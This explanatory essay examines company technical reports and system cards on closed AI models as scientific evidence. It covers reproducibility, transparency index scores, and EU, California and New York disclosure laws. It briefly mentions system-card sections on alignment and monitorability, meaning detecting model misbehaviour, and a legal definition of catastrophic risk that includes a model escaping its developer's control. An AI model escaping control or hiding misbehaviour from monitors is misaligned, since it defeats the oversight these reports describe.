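# Company technical reports on closed AI models as scientific evidence

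## How company reports took the place of peer-reviewed papers

A technical report on an AI model is a company's description of its own model, published without review by a journal or conference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all describe their large language models this way. A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, writes software or carries out long tasks. Everything it learns is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts.

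Researchers cite these reports much as they cite papers. They copy scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) from the reports and compare new methods with the models described there. Governments and customers use the reports as evidence that a model is safe. But the reports usually leave out the model's design, the text it was trained on and the amount of computing used to train it, so nobody outside the company can repeat the work. Researchers disagree about whether the reports count as scientific evidence at all. This disagreement is fairly recent. In 2020, OpenAI still presented its main language model at an academic conference, in a paper that gave most of these details.

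### What reviewers check

A peer-reviewed paper is one that other researchers in the field have read and judged before publication. In machine learning, the most important venues are conferences, and NeurIPS is among the largest. Authors submit a manuscript, several volunteers score and comment on it without knowing who wrote it, the authors reply, and a more senior researcher recommends accepting or rejecting it.

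Reviewers work from the text. They can ask whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the authors compared their method with fair alternatives, and whether a competent reader could repeat the experiment from the description. They can also demand a missing controlled comparison, which tests one change with everything else held equal. They almost never repeat the experiment themselves, because they have a few weeks and other papers to review, and no reviewer could retrain a model that took thousands of processors to train. Invented or mistaken numbers will usually pass review if they are consistent with one another. Other groups can check the work more rigorously after publication by trying to repeat it, and much of the value of review lies in making authors write down enough for them to do so.

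### The documents that skip review

A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post online before peer review or instead of it. Most preprints in this field go to the server arXiv, whose moderators screen submissions but do not peer-review them. A technical report can look like a preprint and often appears on the same server, but it describes the company's own product, and no journal or conference ever reviews it.

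The model card began as an academic proposal. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues suggested that every released model should come with a page or two in a fixed format. The card would describe the model, its intended uses, the groups of people or conditions that might affect its accuracy, how its makers measured that accuracy and on what data, the training data, the results, and any ethical concerns and caveats. They wanted separate scores for each group of people because a good average could hide bad results for some group. Even the original template let developers give only minimal information about their training data if they could not describe it in full.

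A system card is a longer company document on a released AI product, mostly about its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) opens with its stated purpose, which is to detail the company's work on understanding and mitigating the model's risks. That purpose does not include explaining how to build the model. The document is called a "system" card because the product includes more than the model. For instance, Anthropic sells a single model with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers both.

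Anthropic also publishes risk reports, including one from August 2026 that that card refers to. In a risk report, a company argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level, such as "low", and gives its evidence. The report covers the company's models together, whereas a system card accompanies one release.

### What a second team would need

To reproduce a model, another team needs to know at least its architecture, training data and training compute. The architecture is the design of the model they would train, including how many layers it has, how wide they are and how information passes between them. The team needs to know the proportions of the training data as well as its sources, since a model trained on all of Wikipedia three times differs from one trained once on half of it. Researchers also need the data to check for contamination, which occurs when a model is trained on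 the test questions or their answers. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in training. The team needs this figure to work out how long to train and what the attempt will cost. Readers also need it to tell whether a higher score comes from a better idea or simply from more compute.

Outsiders can have access to a finished model without knowing how it was built. They can use a closed model only through the company's service, without access to its weights (the trained parameters). Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, test the model under conditions they choose, and examine its internal workings. But if the developer keeps the training data private, outsiders still can't examine how the model was trained. A fully open model, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, also comes with its training data and training code. Outsiders need these releases to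 search the data for test questions or repeat the training from scratch.

### From BERT to GPT-4

Google's BERT is an example of the older practice. Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented it at a computational linguistics conference in 2019. Their paper gave the number of layers and the sources of the training text, which were English Wikipedia and a collection of books. The larger version had 340 million parameters. Google also released the code and the weights. Within months, a team at Facebook and the University of Washington repeated the training with variations and concluded that Google had stopped too early. The same design did considerably better when trained for longer on more text, and the team named the result RoBERTa. The BERT paper's reviewers could not have discovered this by reading it, and the Facebook team could do so only because the paper described the training they needed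 to repeat.

OpenAI departed from that practice in the same year. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Better language models and their implications*. It released a paper, code and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model for fear of misuse. It then released larger versions in steps, ending with the full weights that November, and called this a staged release. OpenAI posted the paper on its own website, and it never went through a conference. The paper described the architecture and how the researchers had gathered their text from web pages, but OpenAI did not release the text itself.

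GPT-3 followed in May 2020, and its paper was peer-reviewed at NeurIPS, where it won one of that year's best-paper awards. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described eight models of increasing size and gave the layers, width, batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments of its parameters) and learning rate (how large those adjustments are) for each. The biggest had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide. The paper also broke down the training text by source. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of the text used in training, a second set of web pages 22%, two collections of books 8% each and Wikipedia 3%.

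With figures like these a reader can do sums. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, so the largest needed about

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

The authors gave their own totals in an appendix, and named the type of chip.

Brown and colleagues also disclosed that a bug had made their filter miss some of the overlaps it was meant to remove between the training text and the benchmarks. Training the model again would have cost too much, so they estimated the effect and left out or marked with an asterisk the results that looked inflated. Reviewers at NeurIPS could judge whether that analysis was sensible, but they could not rerun the filter because OpenAI did not publish the training set.

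OpenAI did not publish the weights of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and outsiders could use it only through the company's service. GPT-3 was therefore a closed model with an informative paper, a combination that has since become rare among the leading companies. The paper was detailed enough for researchers at Meta to train an approximate copy in 2022, OPT-175B, with the same number of layers and the same width. They had to assemble their own data, since the paper identified the two book collections only as "internet-based".

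OpenAI published the 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023. The report names "OpenAI" as its author and lists individual contributors at the end. In a short section on scope, OpenAI says that GPT-4 is a Transformer (the standard design for language models since 2017), that it was trained on publicly available and licensed data, and that it was then trained further using human feedback. Citing competition and safety, the company gives "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction" or training method.

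The report still contains research, in an odd form. One of its main results is that OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. The team fitted a curve,

L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where C is the compute that a model's training used and L is its final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Fitted to models with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the curve predicted the large model's loss accurately. That is a substantial finding, and a useful one for anybody planning an expensive training run. But the plot gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so a reader can see that the points lie on the line without learning what any of them cost. OpenAI adds that it registered its forecasts of GPT-4's coding ability before training ended. Registering a prediction in advance is good scientific practice, though here readers have only the company's word for the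 date.

Test results fill much of the GPT-4 technical report. They include 34 rows of exam scores, ranging from a simulated bar exam to three levels of sommelier theory. GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test takers on the bar exam. A system card follows the appendices and covers bias, disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and other dangers. The card was an attachment to the report in 2023, but by 2026 system cards had become the main documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about new models.

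### A 2026 system card beside the GPT-3 paper

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers two models, Astra and Sol, and is available as a set of web pages and as a PDF. It begins with a change log and a safety overview, followed by short sections on data and training and on how OpenAI uses the models internally. Next is the preparedness assessment, where OpenAI rates the models on three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A long part on safeguards follows. The biology material takes up pages 7 to 22, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). One biology test uses 21 unpublished results from academic laboratories. For each hypothesis, the model has to estimate how likely the experiment was to support it.

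The abstract of the GPT-3 paper gave the model's size. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported the risk ratings from the new card, which were "Critical" in cybersecurity and "High" in biology and chemistry for both models, and "High" in self-improvement for Astra alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published eleven weeks earlier, gives page numbers in its table of contents, so readers can roughly estimate the size of the change.

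| | GPT-3 paper (Brown and colleagues, 2020) | OpenAI's system cards, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | 31 named researchers | The company |
| Outside scrutiny | Conference reviewers | No conference review; the GPT-6 Astra card has sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research |
| Architecture | Table covering eight models | No section of its own |
| Training data | Five sources, with token counts and shares | About a page in the GPT-6 Astra card, shared with training |
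| Compute and hardware | Appendix on compute; chip type named | No section of its own |
| Capability tests | About 19 pages of language tasks | Largely tests of dangerous capabilities, with 16 pages on biology in the GPT-6.2 card |
| Risks and behaviour | About 5 pages on misuse, bias and energy use | In the GPT-6 Astra card, about 23 pages on alignment and 28 on monitorability |

Alignment here means whether the model does what its developer and users intend, such as respecting restrictions and telling the truth about its own work. Monitorability is how well people can detect misbehaviour by watching what the model does and reading its written reasoning. There was little reason to test GPT-3 for either, since it completed passages of text and did not act on anyone's computer. Part of the growth therefore reflects what the products can now do. Readers will learn far more about how a model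 handles an obstacle in the middle of a task from a 2026 card than they could have from the GPT-3 paper.

The description of training data in these reports has shrunk to something close to a formula. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) lists three kinds of data, one more than the GPT-4 report: public internet text, material from partner companies, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. The corresponding passage in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 begins with the same words. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate document required by European law, gives somewhat more detail about that model.

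Anthropic's cards follow the same pattern at greater length. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The November card for Claude Fable 5.2 opens with a summary of the training. It then covers the evaluations required by Anthropic's safety policy, cybersecurity, safeguards and the model's conduct as an agent, followed by an alignment section with subdivisions as fine as 6.6.2.1.3. It also includes an assessment of the model's welfare. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who works through each new card as it comes out, gave the training summary one sentence, saying that it did not differ meaningfully from earlier ones. His commentary on OpenAI's November card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and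 Sol* (2026), goes straight from the safety overview to internal deployment, skipping the section on data and training between them.

Some of the most striking capability results now appear in launch announcements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In 2020, results of that size would have been the subject of a paper.

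System cards also change after publication. Anthropic added a list of corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 two days after publishing the card. Several figures had used the name Mythos instead of Fable, and the card had misstated the effort setting at which the model did best on Vending-Bench, one of the benchmarks. The list makes the corrections easy to follow, but anyone who cites a number from a card also needs to give the version's date.

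## What the reports disclose, what they omit and what the law requires

OpenAI's GPT-4 report lists its omissions in one sentence. Most companies don't list theirs, so a reader needs a fixed set of questions to notice them. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have put such questions to the leading developers three times since 2023 and publish the answers as the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, is trained on broad data and can serve many purposes.

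### How the index works

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what a company has made public. One is whether the company discloses the size of its training data, and another is whether it has a policy to protect whistleblowers. Each yes earns one point. About a third of the indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and compute. The rest concern the model itself and what happens after its release.

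For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched for the answers themselves. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) instead asked each company to report on its flagship model, and the company could include facts it had never published. Two researchers scored every answer independently and discussed any disagreements. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) followed the same procedure for the seven companies that sent in reports. For another six, including Anthropic, the researchers filled in the forms themselves, using an AI agent to help with the search.

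In 2025, giving companies the chance to respond raised the average score by almost 10 points and the score of the Israeli company AI21 Labs by 19, so a score partly measures how hard a company works on its answers. Scorers give a point when a company discloses the information, and for most questions about training they cannot check whether it is true.

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that ten companies averaged 37 points for transparency in 2023. Meta scored highest, with 54 for Llama 2, and the lowest score was 12. The average rose to 58 across 14 developers in May 2024, then fell to 40.69 across 13 companies in December 2025, which the researchers' summaries round to 40 or 41. In the December 2025 index, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. xAI and the image-generation company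 Midjourney scored 14 each.

The December 2025 edition is still the latest. Wan and colleagues have since published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal. The models it covers, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, are now old.

### The 2025 scores by subject

Scores vary widely by area, which the totals don't show. The table gives the percentage of indicators that companies satisfied in 11 of the areas Wan and colleagues scored.

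| Subject | All 13 companies | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its training data | 31 | 25 | 33 | 8 |
| Size and make-up of the training data | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | 26 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 38 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Capabilities and their evaluation | 40 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Risks and their evaluation | 32 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Safeguards in the model | 37 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
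| Amount and kind of use | 25 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Who uses the model, and for what | 29 | 29 | 29 | 14 |
| Monitoring after release | 43 | 57 | 43 | 71 |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69 | 100 | 80 | 60 |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclose more than average about risks and safeguards but almost nothing about how they built their models. Their 2026 system cards have the same imbalance.

Companies disclose least about their training data. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on its size and make-up, and only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells models to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training runs used. The research group Epoch AI estimates compute for models whose developers do not disclose it, and its highest estimates are for models from the developers that disclose least.

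Companies publish test results much more readily, but seldom in a form that others can check. Twelve of the 13 companies disclosed evaluations of their model's capabilities. Only AI21 Labs and IBM also released the code and prompts that another team would need to repeat the tests, and none of the 13 disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions. Brown and colleagues had attempted to measure that overlap for GPT-3. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model for risks before release and reported the results when it came out.

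On disclosure after a model's release, companies scored well for documents they would want for legal reasons anyway. Every company published its terms of use and said what users may not do with the model. No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model, although Anthropic had released an analysis of a million conversations.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly all of these questions and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI or Google could do so without much commercial harm. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, so its rivals had no frontier model to copy, and its customers are businesses that ask where the training data came from. Writer, which also sells to businesses but keeps its model closed, scored 72. Releasing a model's weights did not guarantee a good score, since DeepSeek, Meta and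 Alibaba all released theirs and scored 32, 31 and 26.

### Whether transparency really fell

The drop from 58 to 40 got most of the attention. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported the decline in its title, though it also mentioned that the criteria had changed. A fairer comparison, using the published scores, shows a much smaller drop.

The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell 6 points, from 55 to 49, while the overall average fell 17. The rest of the overall drop comes from the change in which companies were included. The five that appeared only in the 2024 edition averaged about 63, whereas the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22.

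Two of the nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, did not write their own reports in 2025. This tends to lower a company's score, because the researchers can then find only what is public. The seven companies that wrote reports in both years averaged 56 in 2024 and 54 in 2025. Large gains by IBM and Writer kept that average from falling further. The other five companies' scores all fell, Meta's by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14.

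The questions changed as well. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers reworked the other 36. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point for stating that its language model was capable of "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it deliberately trained for. A few became easier. For instance, companies now have to disclose only their five largest data sources instead of all of them. Totals from the two years therefore measure somewhat different things, even for the same company.

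The 2024 average of 58 was also unusually high. For that edition, companies disclosed new information in their forms, on an average of 16.6 indicators each, so their technical reports alone contained less information than the score suggests.

Facts that a company once disclosed and later left out are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens with 6.00 × 10²³ operations, about twice the compute of GPT-3. It gave neither figure for its next flagship. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Meta published a long technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret because its flagship was a small open-weight model in 2024 and a closed model in 2025, so the fall does not show that the company disclosed less about the same kind of product.

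Several important developers did withdraw information between 2024 and 2025, but the 17-point drop mostly reflects a different list of companies and a harder test. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports when the researchers approached them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

### The European Union's AI Act

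The AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, its term for foundation models, since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act requires developers to give different information to different readers. The Commission's AI Office can ask a developer for technical documentation that covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training compute, training time and energy use, as well as where the training data came from and how the developer selected it. This is nearly everything another team would need to reproduce the model, but the Office has to keep it confidential. Businesses that build products on the model receive a shorter document about what it can do and where it fails.

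The developer must give the public a summary of the training content. The AI Office's template asks the developer to name the large public datasets it used, to list the web domains from which it collected the most text, and to state whether it used licensed, synthetic or user data. The developer gives the amount of text only as a range, and one range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which includes both GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and a training set 30 times larger. OpenAI published its summary for GPT-6 Astra because of this rule, and Wan and colleagues expected the rule to raise scores on training data in the next edition of the index.

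The Act places stricter duties on developers of models that could pose what it calls systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a safety report on each such model, but they must publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. For the rest of their documentation, the Code says they are "encouraged to consider whether the documented information can be disclosed". When the 2025 index came out, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed in full, xAI had signed in part and Meta had not signed. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet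 them.

One caution about the index's account of the Act is that Bommasani, who leads the index, was also one of the Code's 13 authors.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is narrower in scope than the European law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, and an analysis by the California Legislature described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" built on transparency.

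*California SB 53* (2025), a statute reproduced by AGORA, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over 300 times the compute of GPT-3. Every developer that releases such a model must publish a transparency report with basic product information: the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also publish and follow a framework for managing such risks. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping to make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

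The law accepts a system card, a type of document that companies invented themselves, as a transparency report if it contains the required items. The law allows a company to redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

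Other information goes only to the state of California. Large developers send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both kinds of filing are exempt from the state's public records law.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this design in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. The state trusts companies to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies are supposed to verify their claims. They also write that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for such assessments. Contributors to the report have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

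California is considering stricter requirements. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release of 18 November, presents recommendations for safety standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing during training and after release, and the power to shut down a dangerous model. The mandatory testing is still a proposal, but Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors.

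Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers of frontier models will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk-management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The final text is much closer to California's law than the original was. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that it adopts the same $500 million revenue threshold and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York goes further than California in giving its financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules under the Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance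 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The duties could therefore become more specific without a new statute.

Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three states face federal opposition. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

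### Liability for false claims

A duty to publish does little good if the company can publish something false. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and forbids large developers to misstate whether they follow their own frameworks. An inflated coding score would not break this law. The ban also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

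Older laws cover more kinds of claim. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, and the Commission does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. The Commission also expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before making them. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Commission alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate on general text in independent testing because its underlying model had been trained only on academic writing. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence. The same reasoning could apply to a benchmark score in a launch announcement, but it would be harder to apply to a score that is correct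 under test conditions few customers would recreate.

Under securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material falsehood in the company's registration statement, or over the omission of a fact that the law required, without proving intent. Rule 10b-5 covers statements made elsewhere, but investors must show that the company knew a claim was false or was reckless about it. In 1998 a federal appeals court held that a drug company's detailed advertisements in medical journals might fall under this rule, because analysts could use them to value its shares. The investors later lost because they could not show that the company had known its claims were false when it made them. A system card reaches investors in much the same way, and anyone suing over it would have the same difficulty proving what the company knew.

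These laws do much less about omissions. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an omission violates rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. An investor therefore could not sue a company under that ban merely for leaving out its model's size. Liability gives readers some reason to believe the specific claims in a report, but it also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. Wan and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits is one reason companies publish less about risks than about capabilities.

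### What the laws leave unpublished

Neither the AI Act nor the state laws require a company to publish its model's architecture, number of parameters or training compute. They also don't require it to release the code and prompts behind its benchmark scores, or to measure and publish how many test questions were in the training data. Europe requires the training data summary described above, and a separate California law, AB 2013, has required a high-level description of the datasets since January 2026. Neither requires each source's share of the training mix, which the GPT-3 paper gave. The state laws focus on catastrophe and don't cover ordinary failures such as biased or unreliable answers.

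Much of the information that the laws require goes to officials. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that voluntary commitments and recent legislation increasingly direct disclosure "behind closed doors". The Partnership, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016, reviewed more than 150 documents to see how 13 organizations report on the effects of their models. The leading organizations made significant progress in sharing how people use their models, which was one of the weakest subjects in the 2025 index. They made only moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, and the other organizations made little. The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and what it might do to jobs, but cannot tell how common harms and serious incidents are.

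The statutes support the Partnership's description, although much of this private information was never public. Before SB 53, no California law gave a public official the right to see a company's assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The Office of Emergency Services now receives a summary, which improves oversight but does not help researchers judge a system card. From January 2027, the Office must also report every year on the incidents it has reviewed. That information will be anonymized and aggregated, so readers may not learn which company or model was involved.

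## The view that a closed model's report is not scientific evidence

Some researchers think that a company's report on a closed model isn't scientific evidence. In their view, a scientific result comes with enough information for others to find out if it is wrong. OpenAI's conclusions about GPT-4 may be sound, but readers of the report can't tell, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size or training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat GPT-4's training and look for mistakes, as the Facebook team did with BERT.

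The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has compared closed AI models to Coca-Cola's secret formula. He doesn't expect Coca-Cola to publish the formula, but he won't give the company scientific credit for advances that nobody else knows anything about.

### Rogers's rule for reviewers

In April 2023, a few weeks after the GPT-4 report came out, Anna Rogers proposed a rule for peer reviewers in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (2023): "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline." A baseline is an existing method that a new one has to beat. By 2025, Rogers was editor-in-chief of ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for computational linguistics conferences, according to Quanta Magazine (2025).

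The rule defines its terms strictly. An open model is one that people can download, run offline and share even after its maker withdraws it, and the maker must document the training data for every version. Many open-weight models fail that test. A model is reasonably reproducible if its makers have published enough code, data and information about computing for someone to build it again, allowing for some random variation, even if hardly anyone could afford to. Rogers gives the example of BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, which qualifies even though reproducing it would take a supercomputer. The GPT-3 paper passed peer review but does not qualify, because OpenAI did not release the weights or the training text.

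Suppose a researcher modifies the Transformer and the new model outscores GPT-4. The researcher can't conclude that the modification caused the improvement, because GPT-4 might already contain it. The two models might also differ in size, training data or training settings, any of which could explain the gap. The test questions may also have been in GPT-4's training data. Rogers concludes that a model developer can learn from GPT-4's score only that some unspecified combination of methods and data can reach it.

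Closed models also cause problems for other kinds of research. Someone who writes a new benchmark and runs it on a closed model has to send the questions to the company, which may train on them. Opting out doesn't help much, because one colleague who forgets to do so is enough to spoil a public test. A closed model's surprising abilities may also reflect its training data. For example, ChatGPT can play chess, though badly, but this is less remarkable for a language model if it was trained on many chess games.

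Some of the post's examples are less convincing than the rule itself. ChatGPT had become famous for explaining, in the style of the King James Bible, how to remove a peanut butter sandwich from a VCR. When Rogers's group tried to repeat this, they typed "CVR" by mistake and got generic advice on cleaning something sticky off something electrical. They took this as a sign that the model was relying on instructions from the web. One typo in one prompt is weak evidence for that, and a person might have been just as confused.

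Under the rule, reviewers can't reject a paper because GPT-4 is missing from the results, but researchers can still test closed models. Those who don't can claim an improvement over the best open model, a smaller claim, but one that others can examine.

Rogers was writing about papers by outsiders, but her reasoning applies even more strongly to the company's own report. An outsider who tests a closed model has at least chosen the questions and seen the answers, while a reader of the report often has only the score.

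### The versioning problem and the prime-number test

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), by Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, was the first systematic analysis of which kinds of research the secrecy damages, and it took three years to appear. They look at studies that draw conclusions about how a model will behave in future, and identify three problems, which they call versioning, credit assignment and information restriction.

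The versioning problem is that test results for "GPT-4" can be relied on only while the name refers to the same model. Companies update their products often and don't always announce it. They also retire old models, and then nobody can repeat the studies that used them. Even when a model stays fixed, changes in hardware or arithmetic precision can alter its answers, and companies rarely disclose those changes.

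The best-known example dates from 2023, when OpenAI offered dated snapshots of GPT-4 from March and June. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked both snapshots whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March snapshot was right 97.6% of the time and the June snapshot 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the paper seemed to confirm it.

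Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They instead tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March snapshot labeled almost all of these prime, and the June snapshot labeled almost all of them composite. In their view, neither snapshot was testing for primes; both were guessing, and the usual guess changed from "prime" in March to "composite" in June.

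Chen and colleagues revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites, drawn at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June snapshot answered "composite" about 99% of the time, which gets roughly half the questions right. Someone could match the March score, which looks more like real skill, by checking only the last digit. About two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so answering "composite" for those numbers and "prime" for the rest would also score about 84%.

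This doesn't prove that the March snapshot used the shortcut. Chen and colleagues read its reasoning on eight numbers, judged it mostly sound, and found that it reached the right answer on seven. But Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that it tended to list the possible divisors without dividing by them. The shortcut would also explain why the snapshot did so badly on their composites, since none of those ends in an even digit or a 5.

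More broadly, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat. Its behaviour depends heavily on later fine-tuning, which companies do cheaply and often. The June snapshot had also stopped writing out its reasoning when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4. They saw evidence here that its behaviour had changed, but none that it had lost capabilities.

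Who was right hardly matters for the versioning problem. A researcher who reported in the spring of 2023 that GPT-4 could recognize primes would have been describing a version that most users no longer had by the summer. But the episode also counts somewhat in favour of closed models, because OpenAI had dated its snapshots and Chen and colleagues had published their prompts and the models' responses, so a second team could rerun the test and find the flaw. A company could make such checks routine by letting users choose an exact version and keeping old versions available for years. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that firmly commits to this, and the two GPT-3.5 snapshots that Chen and colleagues tested are already unavailable.

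### Credit assignment and restricted information

ChatGPT and Claude are products that contain more than a language model. The company adds hidden instructions to the user's question, and the product may search the web, run other software, reason in hidden steps or filter the answer. Nobody outside the company can tell which part produced a result, which is called the credit assignment problem. The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni has jokingly made the point that outsiders don't know what ChatGPT consists of. A language model with a calculator, for example, does better at arithmetic than the same model alone, so its score doesn't measure how well the model itself calculates.

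Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way for outsiders to solve this. If companies fixed the versioning problem, researchers could evaluate and compare complete products, but they still couldn't conclude that one product did better because of its design or training.

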